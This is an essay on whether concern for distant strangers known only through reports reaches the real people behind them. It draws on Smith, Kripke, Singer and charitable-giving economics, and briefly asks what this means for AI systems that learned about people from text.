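# Human concern for distant strangers known only through reports, and what it suggests about AI that learned about people from text

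## What it means to care about someone known only through reports

People often care about strangers they know only through words or pictures. They send money after an earthquake, follow a missing child's case in the newspaper for weeks, or grieve over the letters of a soldier who died a century ago. Philosophers, psychologists and historians have all studied this kind of concern and asked to what extent it is directed at the real people behind the words and pictures.

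A famous early treatment comes from the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he supposes that an earthquake has swallowed the whole empire of China and imagines how "a man of humanity in Europe", with no connection to the place, would take the news. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is and, if he had a taste for speculation, work out what the disaster would do to European trade. Then he would return to his business or his pleasures as calmly as if nothing had happened. He would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day, but "provided he never saw them", he would snore over the ruin of a hundred million people.

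Smith added the passage after the first edition of 1759. D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie, who edited the Glasgow edition of Smith, date it to 1760 and suggest that the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 may have prompted it. They also note a possible echo of David Hume, who had written that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. *Adam Smith and the Chinese Earthquake*, a book chapter on the passage and its period, describes it as probably the first moral conjecture based on news travelling between continents. Smith assumes the news will arrive and is interested in how it affects the man who reads it.

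Smith also asks whether the same man would let the hundred million die to save his finger. He answers that human nature "startles with horror at the thought", and that the world has never produced a villain capable of entertaining it. So a man who feels next to nothing for these strangers would still refuse to trade their lives for a small part of his own body. Smith wants to know how one person can have both "passive feelings" that are nearly always selfish and "active principles" that are often generous. Some critics consider only the man's snoring and take the passage to show how little sympathy can do.

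Smith thinks conscience restrains the man. Benevolence, in his view, is a feeble spark, far too weak to hold self-love in check. He pictures conscience as an impartial spectator, a third person with no tie to either side, and explains it by comparison with eyesight. From his desk, a landscape of woods and mountains seems only to cover a little window, and looks smaller than the room he is sitting in. He corrects the impression by imagining himself at a spot equally far from both. People correct for moral distance in the same way, and from long habit they hardly notice doing it. They are then moved by a love of what is honourable and of the dignity of their own characters, which Smith says outright is not the love of mankind. The man's refusal therefore protects the Chinese even though love for them is not his motive.

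Two things change between the halves of Smith's passage about the finger. The man goes from only feeling to choosing, and he also gains power over the outcome. In the first half the earthquake is already over, while in the second the hundred million live or die by his decision. Smith has him choose whether to destroy people, which is a weaker test of concern than whether to help them. Someone might refuse to kill strangers to save a finger and still send nothing to the survivors of a real earthquake. Smith believed that conscience calls for generosity as well as restraint, but his example supports only restraint, and it rests on his own sense of what anybody would do.

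Bernard Mandeville was less hopeful than Smith. *Adam Smith and the Chinese Earthquake* discusses Smith's passage alongside Mandeville's 1723 essay against charity schools, which considers how people react to news that three or four thousand strangers have been killed by the sword or drowned. Mandeville wrote that we say we pity them, and perhaps believe it, but he thought this was mere politeness, forgotten within two minutes. People with lively imaginations might feel something resembling compassion, about as strong as what they feel at a tragedy in the theatre.

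Smith criticized moralists who want everyone to grieve over distant misery. He reckoned that for each person in pain there are twenty in tolerable circumstances, and saw no reason to weep with the one rather than rejoice with the twenty. He thought such grief was beyond most people's powers, and also useless, because anxiety about those whom "we can neither serve nor hurt" makes us miserable without doing them any good. *Adam Smith and the Chinese Earthquake* reads him as making sympathy for the Chinese victims a moral obligation, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that distant people are entitled to our good wishes but that anxiety on their account is no part of our duty. His claim that such grief is useless also depends on how little a reader in Glasgow could then do for anyone in China. A person who can send $20 by phone is in a different position, and falls under Smith's rule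 for cases where other people's happiness does depend on our conduct.

### Report, referent and concern

A *report*, as the term is used here, is any text, picture, broadcast or record through which someone learns of a person they have not met. News stories, charity appeals, photographs, parish registers and novels are all reports. The *referent* is the real person, if there is one, whom a report is about, such as the flood survivor in a press photograph. Readers have wept for Anna Karenina, although she is fictional and the novel about her therefore has no referent.

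Reports can also be about real people and still portray them poorly. Edmund Burke made this complaint to Parliament in 1783, when he asked its members to pity Indians under East India Company rule. He said the sufferers' names were so strange to English ears that sympathy could hardly fix on them, and that his listeners saw India "through a false and cloudy medium". To remedy this, he compared India's territories with the states of Germany, one by one, with the nabob of Oude standing for the king of Prussia. He admitted that the resemblance was not exact, but he gave up some precision for a comparison that would arouse some sympathy.

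*Concern* is harder to define. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, counts actions, feelings and motivations as parts of it. This broad definition is useful because people often have one part without the others. Schwitzgebel starts from Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, who held that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. Mengzi did not claim that everyone would try to save the child, so his onlooker may feel compassion and still not act. Smith's European, by contrast, behaves as a concerned person would while feeling very little.

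Another of Mengzi's stories concerns King Xuan, a despot who saw an ox being led to a ritual slaughter, could not bear its frightened look, and told his attendant to use a sheep instead. The king's pity was real, but it led him to sacrifice an animal he had not seen. Mengzi urged him to extend to his people the kindness he had shown the ox. In Schwitzgebel's reconstruction of this method, we notice that distant cases resemble nearby ones that already move us, and we extend our concern to them to the extent that the resemblance is relevant. To do that we have to know what the distant case is like, and when we know a stranger only through a report, that knowledge depends on how accurate and complete the report is.

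### Existence, accuracy and effect

Concern fully reaches a person when (1) the person exists, (2) the concern depends on their actual situation, and (3) the action taken benefits them. I will call these conditions existence, accuracy and effect. Accuracy requires that the concern would have been different if the person's situation had been different.

In an invented case, a charity publishes an appeal about Samira, aged nine, with her photograph. Drought has ruined the harvest in her village, and her family eats once a day. A thousand people read the appeal and give $20 each. The charity spends the $20,000 on grain for fifty households in the village, including Samira's. If what the charity wrote is true and the grain keeps her fed until the next harvest, the donors cared about a real child, were right about what she needed, and helped her.

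In another version of the case, the donors, the money and the grain are the same, but Samira does not exist. A writer at the charity combined four children in the village to create her, using one girl's photograph, a second girl's name, and the family troubles of two others. Each detail is true of one of the children, and all four families still get their grain, so only the existence condition fails. But a donor who wonders next spring how Samira is doing is wondering about no one. Strictly, though, if there is no Samira, she has no situation for the donors to be right about and no interests for the grain to serve. The accuracy and effect conditions are met only because they can be applied to the four real children instead. If the writer had invented the children and the village too, none of the conditions would have anything to apply to.

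Suppose instead that Samira is real, but better off than some of her neighbours. Her father earns a wage mending roads, and the family eats twice a day. The photographer stopped at the first house he came to and did not walk up the valley, where twenty households eat once a day or less. The $400 of grain still helps Samira, so effect holds, but accuracy does not. Accuracy could fail even if the appeal had truthfully mentioned only a drought, a nine-year-old girl and some hungry evenings. Many readers would still have pictured the worst-off child in the village and given because of that picture. If they had known about the valley, some of them would have wanted Samira's $400 to go there.

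Finally, suppose Samira is exactly as hungry as the donors believe, but their money doesn't help her. The charity spends the $20,000 on a water pump that breaks in its first week, and no one within a day's drive can fix it. The donors had the right girl and an accurate picture of her life, but she gets nothing. In a less bleak version, the charity sends the grain to another district, where fifty other households eat it. That may do as much good as the original plan, but it still doesn't help Samira. Some donors would feel cheated, but others wouldn't mind at all, which suggests that they were never giving to Samira in particular.

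The donors can't tell these cases apart from their own experience. A thousand people read the same page, feel the same pity and give $20 each, whether or not a girl called Samira lives in the village. To find out, somebody has to go there or at least check the accounts. A strong feeling is therefore poor evidence that the concern has reached anyone. Concern can also reach someone only in part. An appeal can be right about a child's meals but wrong about her father's wage, and a sack of grain can help her a little.

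In Smith's earthquake example, there is no doubt that the victims existed or that the news is true. The man's sorrow fails on effect because it does nothing for the dead. It also fails on accuracy of scale, which the Samira case leaves out. He knows how many people died, but his sorrow doesn't reflect that number.

### Four terms for concern and numbers

Psychologists and economists have several names for ways that concern may not reflect how many people need help. The *identifiable victim effect* is the reported tendency to give more to one specified person than to people described by numbers. *Compassion fade* is the reported decline in feeling or helping as the number of people in need rises; the psychology paper *Compassion Fade* applies the term to both. *Psychic numbing* is a weak or absent emotional response to suffering on a large scale. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic,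 2007) uses it to explain why people who would make great efforts to rescue one victim can stay indifferent to genocide. *Scope insensitivity* is valuing help about equally whether it reaches few people or many.

In the example of the invented village, an identifiable victim effect would mean that donors give more when they see Samira's photograph than when they read a line about fifty hungry households. Compassion fade would mean that they give less when a second and a third child appear with her in the picture. A donor who would give the same $20 to feed fifty households or five hundred is insensitive to scope. Experiments on how far real donors behave in these ways do not all agree.

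Not everyone uses these terms as defined above. *The elusive power of the individual victim*, a paper on charitable appeals, treats psychic numbing and compassion fade as two names for one phenomenon. There is some reason to distinguish them, since numbing concerns only feeling, and Smith's European is numb but would not sacrifice anybody. The paper also states the standard by which these patterns look like mistakes: if all lives have equal value, people should be willing to spend more as more lives are at stake.

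### Systems that learned about people from text

A version of the question now arises for machines. A *language model* is an AI system that developers train first to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to act as an assistant or agent. In the first phase, it receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or forum conversation, and learns to predict what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argues that the system learns in this way to simulate many characters, both fictional and based on real people. Further training draws out and refines one *persona*, the character that users deal with, such as a kind assistant. The training data can also include images and AI-generated material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists more than ten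 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images, but no video or audio. Some of the text comes from users' chats, and some of the material is the output of other AI models. A donor reading about Samira has been hungry and has met children, whereas a language model has had little besides reports, including pictures. If it treats people kindly, that raises the question of whether its kindness has anything to do with real people or only with the figures in its texts. Whether it has any concern at all is disputed. The forum post *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* argues that human empathy has origins in kinship and brain structure that AI systems lack.

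## Philosophical arguments about how thought and concern reach an absent person

To care about Samira, donors must first be able to think about her, and all they have to go on is a page with some sentences and a picture. Twentieth-century philosophers gave two main accounts of how reading the page lets donors think about this particular girl. The accounts disagree about whom the donors are thinking of when the page is wrong.

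### Descriptions and chains

Bertrand Russell set out the older account in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of his 1912 introduction to philosophy. For Russell, we are acquainted with something when we are directly aware of it, without inferring anything. He thought we are acquainted only with colours, sounds and other sense-data, our own memories and feelings, general ideas such as whiteness, and probably the self. We know everything else by description, which means knowing that exactly one thing has a certain property. For example, I can know that the candidate with the most votes will win without knowing who that is.

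Russell held that we know other people, even our friends, only by description. A friend of Bismarck's was acquainted with certain sights and sounds, which he connected with Bismarck's body. Someone who never met Bismarck might think of him as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire", and would rely on "a testimony heard or read" to know that the description fits anyone. Only Bismarck could have a thought with Bismarck himself in it, though the rest of us would like to. Russell thought we could still think about him, because our varying descriptions all pick him out and he is the one we are interested in.

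Russell also ranked cases by their distance from acquaintance. Bismarck's friends are closest to him, followed by people who know him from history. The man with the iron mask is further off, because we know a fair amount about him but not who he was. The longest-lived of men is furthest, because we know only what follows from those words. The ranking also fits Samira's valley. An aid worker has met her, a donor has read about her, and someone who finds the photograph without its caption knows only a face. Anyone can think of "the hungriest child in the valley". On Russell's view, even the aid worker knows Samira by description, so the aid worker and the donor differ only in degree. If knowing people by description ruled out caring about them, nobody could care about anyone else.

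Names are a problem for this account. If "Samira" is short for a description, then Samira is whoever fits it. Saul Kripke argued against this view of names in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970. Moses might have stayed at the Egyptian court, and he would still have been Moses. But if "Moses" meant "the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt", there would have been no Moses if nobody had led them out. A description can settle whom we are naming in the first place, but after that the name refers to that man, whatever we imagine him doing.

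Kripke thought that most speakers can use a name to refer to someone because a chain of communication links them to that person. Parents name a baby Richard Feynman and talk about him to their friends, who talk to others. Someone who overhears the name years later can use it to refer to Feynman, even if they can't remember who said it or tell him apart from other physicists. They can refer to him even if their beliefs about him are false. For example, the only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt had really done the work. He thought it obvious that these people would still be talking about Gödel and getting him wrong, whereas the description theory, on which a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it, implies that they would be talking about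 Schmidt.

The accuracy condition needs something like Kripke's view. To ask whether a donor would have felt differently had Samira been better off, we have to be able to keep hold of one girl while we change her circumstances. If "Samira" simply meant "the hungry nine-year-old in the appeal", a well-fed Samira would be a contradiction. (A follower of Russell can avoid this by using the description once, to find the girl, and then asking what might have happened to her.)

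### A false biography, a composite and a wrong caption

Suppose Samira is real but the appeal's story about her is false. It says she is an orphan who left school to carry water, but her parents are alive and she has never missed a term. By coincidence, the story is true of Leila, who lives two valleys away and is unknown to the charity. If "Samira" just meant whoever fits the story, the donors would be worrying about Leila, which seems absurd. The writer had met Samira and was writing about her, so the donors are worrying about Samira, though they are mistaken about her life.

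A follower of Russell could get the same answer from a better description, such as "the girl this page is about". That description picks out Samira because the writer's dealings with her made the page about her. On either account, the donors depend on somebody else's contact with the child. They can also be concerned about her while believing many false things about her. Donors who wrongly believe Samira is an orphan and want her to find a home are concerned about the right girl, though their wish makes no sense for her.

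It is harder to say whom concern for Samira reaches, because she is a composite. Although each detail about her comes from one of four real children, a puzzle in teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggests that this isn't enough for the concern to reach all four. The name "Santa Claus" goes back to a historical saint, but children who write to Santa Claus aren't unwittingly writing to a fourth-century bishop. The puzzle is why the name doesn't work like "Jonah", which may well refer to a real prophet about whom people told a false story.

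A plausible answer is that at some point people stopped trying to talk about the saint and started telling stories about a character. The charity's writer made the same change in an afternoon. She wasn't lying about the girl whose name she used, because she wasn't writing about that girl. So donors who hope that this Samira is well are not thinking about any real person. The photograph may be an exception, since someone who looks at it and thinks "she needs a meal" is arguably thinking about the girl in it. There is no sharp boundary here either, because a writer can turn a real child into an invented one by changing one detail at a time, and nobody could say which change made the story stop being about the real child.

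In the third case, the charity photographs Amina, and an editor prints the name and story of Samira, another real girl, under the picture. Donors who think "that poor girl Samira" have mixed up two people, because the picture leads to Amina and the name to Samira. Kripke later discussed a similar mix-up, in which two people see Smith in the distance, take him for Jones and remark that Jones is raking the leaves. He held that the name still refers to Jones, although they have noticed Smith. By the same reasoning, donors who write "for Samira" on a cheque have named Samira, although Amina's face moved them. If Amina is hungry and Samira isn't, there may be no fact about which girl they wanted to feed until someone explains the mistake and asks them.

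Mistakes like this can also become permanent. According to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a name's reference can drift even when everyone means to use the name as others do. The usual example is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and became the island's name through a misunderstanding. If newspapers print Amina's picture over Samira's name for thirty years, "Samira" may come to refer to Amina.

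A reader therefore needs to do almost nothing to refer to a distant person, as long as somebody earlier in the chain dealt with that person and meant to report on them. Accuracy is much harder to achieve. Samira's name can still refer to her after twenty careless people have passed it on, but any one of them can introduce an error about how often she eats. If reference fails, readers can't repair it by reading more carefully. Someone has to go back to the writer and find out who, if anyone, the page was about.

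### Wanting this child fed, or whoever is hungry

"The donor wants a hungry child to be fed" can mean two things. The donor may want a particular child, Samira, to be fed, or may want hungry children to get food, whoever they turn out to be. Philosophers call the first kind of wanting *de re* (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* (about what is said). W. V. Quine's example was a man who wants a sloop. He may want one particular boat, or he may just want "relief from slooplessness".

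De re and de dicto concern can lead donors to want different things when circumstances change. Suppose an uncle in the city starts sending money and Samira's family no longer needs the grain. A donor whose concern is purely de re is glad for her and may consider the matter closed, while one whose concern is purely de dicto wants the grain to go to whichever household now eats least. De dicto concern is also still directed at real people in the case of the composite appeal, since there really are hungry children in the village, but it requires the donor to be right about where the hunger is and how bad it is.

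In *Other People*, Kieran Setiya (2023) argues that personal acquaintance plays a role in both love and concern for individuals as such. He draws on Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who based ethics on meeting another person face to face, to explain what this acquaintance is and why it matters. If concern for an individual as such requires acquaintance, donors who know Samira only from a page can name her and want her to be fed but still lack that kind of concern.

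A lot then depends on what counts as acquaintance. Setiya can't mean Russell's kind, since on Russell's account nobody is acquainted with anyone else. If acquaintance requires a meeting, nobody who knows a stranger only from the news can have it, but many readers can if a recording of her voice or a bundle of her letters is enough. The comparison with love has some force, because parents wouldn't accept a replacement child with all the same qualities. But Samira doesn't need the donors to love her, and someone who wants only to relieve hunger in her village might do a better job of getting her the grain she needs.

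In *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, Caspar Hare (2012) notes that people who do wrong often wrong somebody in particular, for example by feeding them contaminated meat or ignoring their S.O.S. Hare asks whether people who don't give to charity can console themselves with the thought that no person is worse off as a result.

Charities buy in bulk, which gives the thought some plausibility. Suppose Samira's charity buys grain only in truckloads, each costing $20,000 and feeding fifty households, and someone keeps back $20. Most likely the same trucks will set off anyway. If the other gifts are equally likely to run out at any point on the way to the next full load, the missing $20 has one chance in a thousand of stopping a truck. The expected loss is

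(1/1,000) × 50 households = 0.05 of a household's grain,

which is just what $20 buys at $400 a household. On average, then, keeping the money does as much harm as it would if the charity bought grain by the cupful. But no household can point to this person and say "you let us go hungry", and if a truck does fail to leave, there may be no fact about which fifty families it would have fed.

If an act were wrong only when a particular person could complain of it, none of a thousand people who each withheld $20 would have done anything wrong, although together they stopped a truck. That is hard to believe, so it seems better to accept that we have some duties that we don't owe to anyone in particular. Hare defends a related idea about bringing people into existence. He thinks it sometimes matters how things would have gone for whoever would have been in your position, even if that person never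 exists.

Caring about a crowd may also differ less from caring about individuals than it seems to. Hare (2016) argues in *Should We Wish Well to All?* that it is fine to act in someone's expected interests when dealing with them alone, and that many such dealings can add up to a single dealing with a group. Suppose a vaccine is very good for children but kills one in 100,000. If a nurse may give it to one child for that child's sake, she may give it to the next, and so on up to a million, although about ten will die. A policy for a million strangers can therefore come from concern for each of them.

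### Identified and statistical lives

Health services and governments face the same question when they divide their budgets. Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, collected essays on the identified lives effect, which is closely related to the identifiable victim effect. One result is that treatment gets money ahead of prevention, because nobody can yet name the people prevention would save. Norman Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, adds that people think they have stronger obligations to identified victims, and will often give more to rescue one of them than to rescue a larger number of unidentified, or statistical, victims.

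Some contractualists defend the preference. Contractualism is the view that an act is right if it follows principles that no one could reasonably reject, and its supporters usually compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. In one example, a trapped miner will die unless his company spends a large sum to dig him out. The same money would strengthen the tunnels and cut the risk of death for each of a thousand other miners by half a percentage point, saving about five of them. Judged by the prospects people face beforehand (*ex ante*), the trapped man has by far the strongest complaint, because he stands to lose his life while each of the others stands to lose half a percentage point in his chance of survival. On this view, the company should dig him out.

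In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen reports the objection that this approach gives moral weight to irrelevant information about identity. Suppose a sealed envelope holds the names of the five miners who will die if the tunnels stay as they are. While it is sealed, the trapped man has the strongest complaint. Once someone opens it, five other men have complaints as strong as his, although the only change is that someone has read their names. Judging by how things turn out (*ex post*) avoids this problem but threatens to rule out useful activities that expose millions of people to a tiny risk, because somebody will eventually die. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with.

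A news story or an appeal identifies one person and leaves everyone else unidentified. In an earlier version of the example, the photographer stopped at the first house he came to. If the published story gives Samira a stronger claim to help than an equally hungry girl further up the valley, she has that claim because the photographer didn't want to walk further. I find this very hard to accept. Reading about Samira may explain why donors want to help her first, but it doesn't show that they ought to. A promise would be different, since donors who had told her family to expect grain would owe them something they didn't owe the neighbours.

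### Sympathy, distance and duty

David Hume tried to explain why people nearby move us more than distant people do. *Against Empathy* (Jesse Prinz, 2011) quotes a passage in which Hume describes noticing the effects of a passion in someone's voice and gestures. The mind moves from these effects to the passion that caused them, and forms so lively an idea of it that the idea turns into the passion itself. The mind can also move from the causes of an emotion to the emotion. Readers of a report rarely hear a voice and often see no gestures, so they have to rely mostly on the causes of the emotion.

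In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume accepted that we sympathize less with remote people than with those close to us, and less with foreigners than with compatriots, but he observed that we approve of the same moral qualities in China as in England. He explained that people who judged only from their own positions would constantly contradict one another, so they agree on a general point of view and judge a person's character by its effects on the people around that person. A diligent servant may win more of our affection than Marcus Brutus, whom we know only from history. We don't conclude that the servant is the better man, because we know we would have admired Brutus more if we had been as close to him.

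Hume conceded that our feelings don't always follow these corrections. The corrections also apply to praise and blame, and a reader can judge Brutus fairly without helping anyone. Smith's impartial spectator was supposed to govern conduct as well as judgment.

Prinz doubts that moral judgement needs sympathy. We can denounce Nero as a despot without thinking of anyone he harmed, and we can classify an act as stealing and be angry about it straight away. He also wonders how anyone could share the feelings of a whole population. If he is right, distance needn't weaken our moral judgements, even if it weakens sympathy. But anger about theft in general may involve no thought of any victim, so it can't count as concern for a particular stranger.

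Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), written while refugees were dying in East Bengal, bases the duty to help distant strangers on two premises, neither of which depends on sympathy. The first is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. The second is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. So someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. The principle makes no exception for distance, so it applies equally to "a Bengali whose name I shall never know". The duty therefore requires that we be able to help, but not that we be able to refer to anyone in particular.

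The most common reply is that Singer asks too much. Saving the child in the pond ruins one set of clothes, but there is always another distant child to save, and under his principle we must keep giving until the next gift would mean sacrificing something comparable to what it prevents. Many philosophers think people may stop well before that. Hare disagrees, and argues in "Rationality and the Distant Needy" that morality and rationality together are very demanding. Even if the reply succeeds, it only limits how much we owe. It doesn't show that we owe less to people far away, because rescuing a new child from a nearby pond every morning would be just as demanding.

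Other critics point out that the passer-by can see what is wrong and knows that pulling the child out will work. These are differences in how accurate the helper's information is and how well the help works. Someone who suspects that the charity's water pump will break has less reason to pay for it, but they would have just as little reason if it were next door.

### Imagining oneself there, or extending concern

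Singer's argument starts from a child the reader already cares about. Schwitzgebel compares it to Mengzi's method of extending concern outward, and contrasts that method with the Golden Rule, which starts from oneself: if I were in someone else's position, I would want to be treated a certain way, so I will treat them that way.

Imagining yourself in another person's place can go wrong even between friends. Suppose you love cherry pie and I loathe it. If you plan my party by asking what you would want, I get cherry pie. You could also imagine having my tastes, but you would already have to know them, and then you could just buy me the chocolate cake I prefer. Donors who picture themselves in Samira's village face a bigger problem, because they know far less about her than you know about a friend. Extending concern from someone close to you to a stranger is risky too. Schwitzgebel admits that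 it is uncertain even whether other four-year-olds would enjoy what one four-year-old enjoys. But donors would probably understand Samira better by thinking of their own nine-year-old than by thinking of themselves.

Schwitzgebel also has some evidence about which approach raises more money. He and his colleagues gave online participants one of ninety arguments for giving to charity, or a control text, and then let them donate from a surprise $10 bonus. Participants gave an average of $3.29 after the eight arguments that asked them to take up another perspective and $3.43 after the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. They gave an average of $3.86 after six arguments that used extension and $3.38 after the rest. However, an independent coder picked out those six after the fact, and with so few arguments, something else they had in common could explain the result.

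Matthew Lindauer and Singer wrote the argument that won the first round of the contest. They wrote that $25 can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. Surely, they argued, the suffering of children in poor countries matters more than a thousandth as much. The organizers had told contestants not to mention specific individuals, so the argument describes no one like Samira and has no biographical details that could be wrong. Readers have to trust that the treatment works and costs no more than $25, but they can check both without identifying any particular child.

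## Models of what a giver's motives respond to

Two readers who accept Lindauer and Singer's argument about trachoma might each send $25, one because they want a child to be able to see and the other because they want to have done something decent that day. Since the gifts are identical, economists try to tell such people apart by varying something else, such as how much others have already given, and seeing how their gifts change.

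### Warm glow and other people's gifts

In the simplest model, which Gary Becker proposed in 1974, a giver cares about the money they keep for themselves, x, and the total the charity provides, G. If G is grain for Samira's village, a sack that the government pays for pleases this giver as much as one they buy themselves. Economists call this pure altruism. The model implies that if the government taxes each giver $20 and spends the money on grain, each will give $20 less, and the village will have no more grain than before. Economists who studied how donations respond to government spending found a much smaller drop.

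Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, therefore let givers care about their own gift, g, as well:

U = U(x, G, g)

Here U is the giver's utility, or overall satisfaction. Each dollar given lowers x and raises both G and g, so it satisfies the giver once through the grain it buys and again because they gave it themselves. The second satisfaction is the *warm glow*. It can be pride, but it can also be relief from guilt, as for a donor who feels guilty until they have given away a tenth of their income. Including g helps explain why big charities have so many donors. Andreoni had argued that if people cared only about x and G, the share of them who contribute would shrink towards zero as the economy grew, which has not happened with the American Red Cross.

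Suppose three people have $100 each, and each would give $50 if nobody else gave anything. The first cares about the total amount of grain, the second about the grain and their own gift (with four times as much weight on the grain), and the third only about their own gift. If utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of x, G and g, a standard assumption, they give these amounts:

| | Cares about the grain | Cares about both | Cares about own gift |
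|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else gives | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| A stranger gives $20 first | $40 | $43 | $50 |
| The government taxes the giver $20 and gives it | $30 | $33 | $40 |

When a stranger gives the village $20, the village needs less. A pure altruist then gives less, while someone who wants only the warm glow of giving gives the same amount as before. This matters for the accuracy condition, because concern that stays the same whatever the village already has isn't responding to the village's situation.

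The bottom row also shows how a test of motives can mislead. The pure warm-glow giver cares nothing for the grain but still cuts their gift by $10 after the tax, only because they have less money. Someone who always gave away 80% of their money for the glow would cut their gift by 80 cents for each dollar of tax and could easily be mistaken for an altruist. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, avoided this problem by measuring the cut, which economists call crowd-out, at two different levels of other people's giving.

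The researchers paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child, aged between one and twelve, whose home had suffered extensive fire damage. A foundation would put a fixed sum towards books for the child, and the student could add any part of $40 or $46. Nobody else was giving the child books. Each student made six decisions with different sums, and the researchers carried out one, chosen at random. One student went along as a monitor to see the cheques posted to the Red Cross, which would hand over the books. The average gift was $20.82.

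When the foundation's share rose from $4 to $10 and the student's own money fell by the same $6, students gave 97 cents less for every dollar moved, nearly the full dollar that pure altruism predicts. When the foundation's share rose from $28 to $34, they gave only 82 cents less per dollar. Andreoni's model can explain the difference. The first few dollars help a child with no books a lot, but once the child has plenty, another dollar adds little, and warm glow becomes a larger part of the reason to give.

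The fall from 97 to 82 cents is uncertain (p = 0.07). When the researchers fitted the model to the students as a group, warm glow had only about 3% of the combined weight on the two motives. When they fitted it to each student separately, they classed 37 as pure altruists, 33 as moved by both motives and eight as moved only by warm glow. The other seven made choices too extreme to classify, mostly by giving everything or nothing every time.

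So people who know a child only from a sheet of instructions can care a lot about what that child receives. But the experiment made every student's gift matter in a way that few appeals do. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues calculate that once others had given more than about $62 towards one child's books, a typical student with $40 would have only warm glow, the satisfaction of giving, as a reason to give another dollar. The threshold would differ for grain or medicine, but the reasoning applies to any large appeal. A donor can care a great deal about hungry children and still give the twentieth dollar to a well-funded charity mainly for that satisfaction.

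### Believing that a gift worked

The students never saw a child open the books, so they were responding to what the instructions told them the child would have. Most people who give to distant strangers also have only a description to rely on. *A theory of good intentions* (Niehaus, 2020) models a giver whose satisfaction depends on the good he believes he has done. If he always found out what happened, he would behave just like someone who cared about the outcome itself, so Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues' results can't rule out this kind of giver.

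Niehaus's giver first receives some information, then makes his gift, and may or may not get news of the result. He can't believe anything that the evidence rules out, but he settles on the most pleasing possibility that remains. His satisfaction is therefore

u(gift) + v(gift, best possibility not ruled out),

where u covers what the gift means for his own pocket and v is his satisfaction at how the recipients are doing.

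Niehaus illustrates this with a choice between giving animals and giving bednets. Suppose instead that a man has $20 for a village and can buy either goats or grain. Goats that thrive provide 10 meals per dollar, but only one project in ten goes that well, and the others provide 2. Grain provides 5 meals per dollar eight times out of ten, and 1 the rest of the time. The averages are

goats: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 meals per dollar
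grain: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 meals per dollar.

The giver in Niehaus's model buys goats for a village, even though grain would feed more people on average. Because he will never learn how the goats fare, he can imagine them thriving and enjoy the belief that he provided 200 meals, when the goats provide an average of 56.

Now suppose a researcher offers him a free and reliable report on both projects before he gives. If the goats are thriving, he will buy goats. If they aren't, he will buy grain, unless the grain project is failing too, in which case goats at 2 meals still beat grain at 1. That works out at

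0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) = 4.96 meals per dollar,

or about 99 meals for his $20. The village would gain 43 meals on average. The giver, though, would exchange a comfortable belief in 200 meals for an average of 99, so he turns the report down. He would accept it if he were sure to learn the outcome later anyway. In that case he would buy grain without the report and expect 84 meals, and with it he could expect 99.

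A partial report could even leave the village worse off. Suppose grain succeeds only two times in ten, so that it averages 1.8 meals per dollar. If a report covers only the goats and finds that they aren't thriving, the giver will switch to grain, because he can still imagine it providing 5. The village then gets 1.8 on average instead of the 2 that the goats would have provided.

Bad news can also lead a donor to give less. A man who spends $50 on goats that yield 2 meals per dollar provides 100 meals. If learning how little the goats yield discourages him so much that he spends only $15 on grain, at 5 meals per dollar, he provides 75 meals. If he spent $25 on grain, he would provide 125. Niehaus thinks this may be why people hesitate to admit that their aid project is failing. They may be right to fear that donors would stop giving to the whole field.

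The model also applies to appeals like the one for Samira. A donor who cares about her welfare would like to believe that she is already eating well, which gives him less reason to send money, and that grain helps a great deal, which gives him more. A charity that wants the largest donations should therefore prove that she is hungry and say nothing about how well the grain works. Niehaus suggests that this is one reason why charities show starving children more often than results. Donors who give out of guilt would rather believe that help is useless, so the charity has to persuade them that it works. On this account, commercial pressure leads charities to present evidence of need and leaves the effect condition largely unchecked.

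Niehaus makes the extreme assumption that a giver can believe in any outcome that is possible. The giver in the example would therefore buy goats even if they thrived only one time in a million. Real donors surely find some hopes too far-fetched. Niehaus cites a survey in which only 3% of American donors said they had compared how effective different charities were, but donors who care about the truth might also skip that comparison. As he acknowledges, learning about charities can take more effort than a small gift justifies, and good information is often hard to find.

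### Evidence and overheads

To test whether donors want to know that aid works, Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood sent American donors fundraising letters, some of which included research evidence of the charity's effectiveness. *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that the evidence did not significantly change giving among infrequent donors, who may not have read the letters. Among frequent donors, it encouraged those who had given larger sums and put off those who had given smaller ones.

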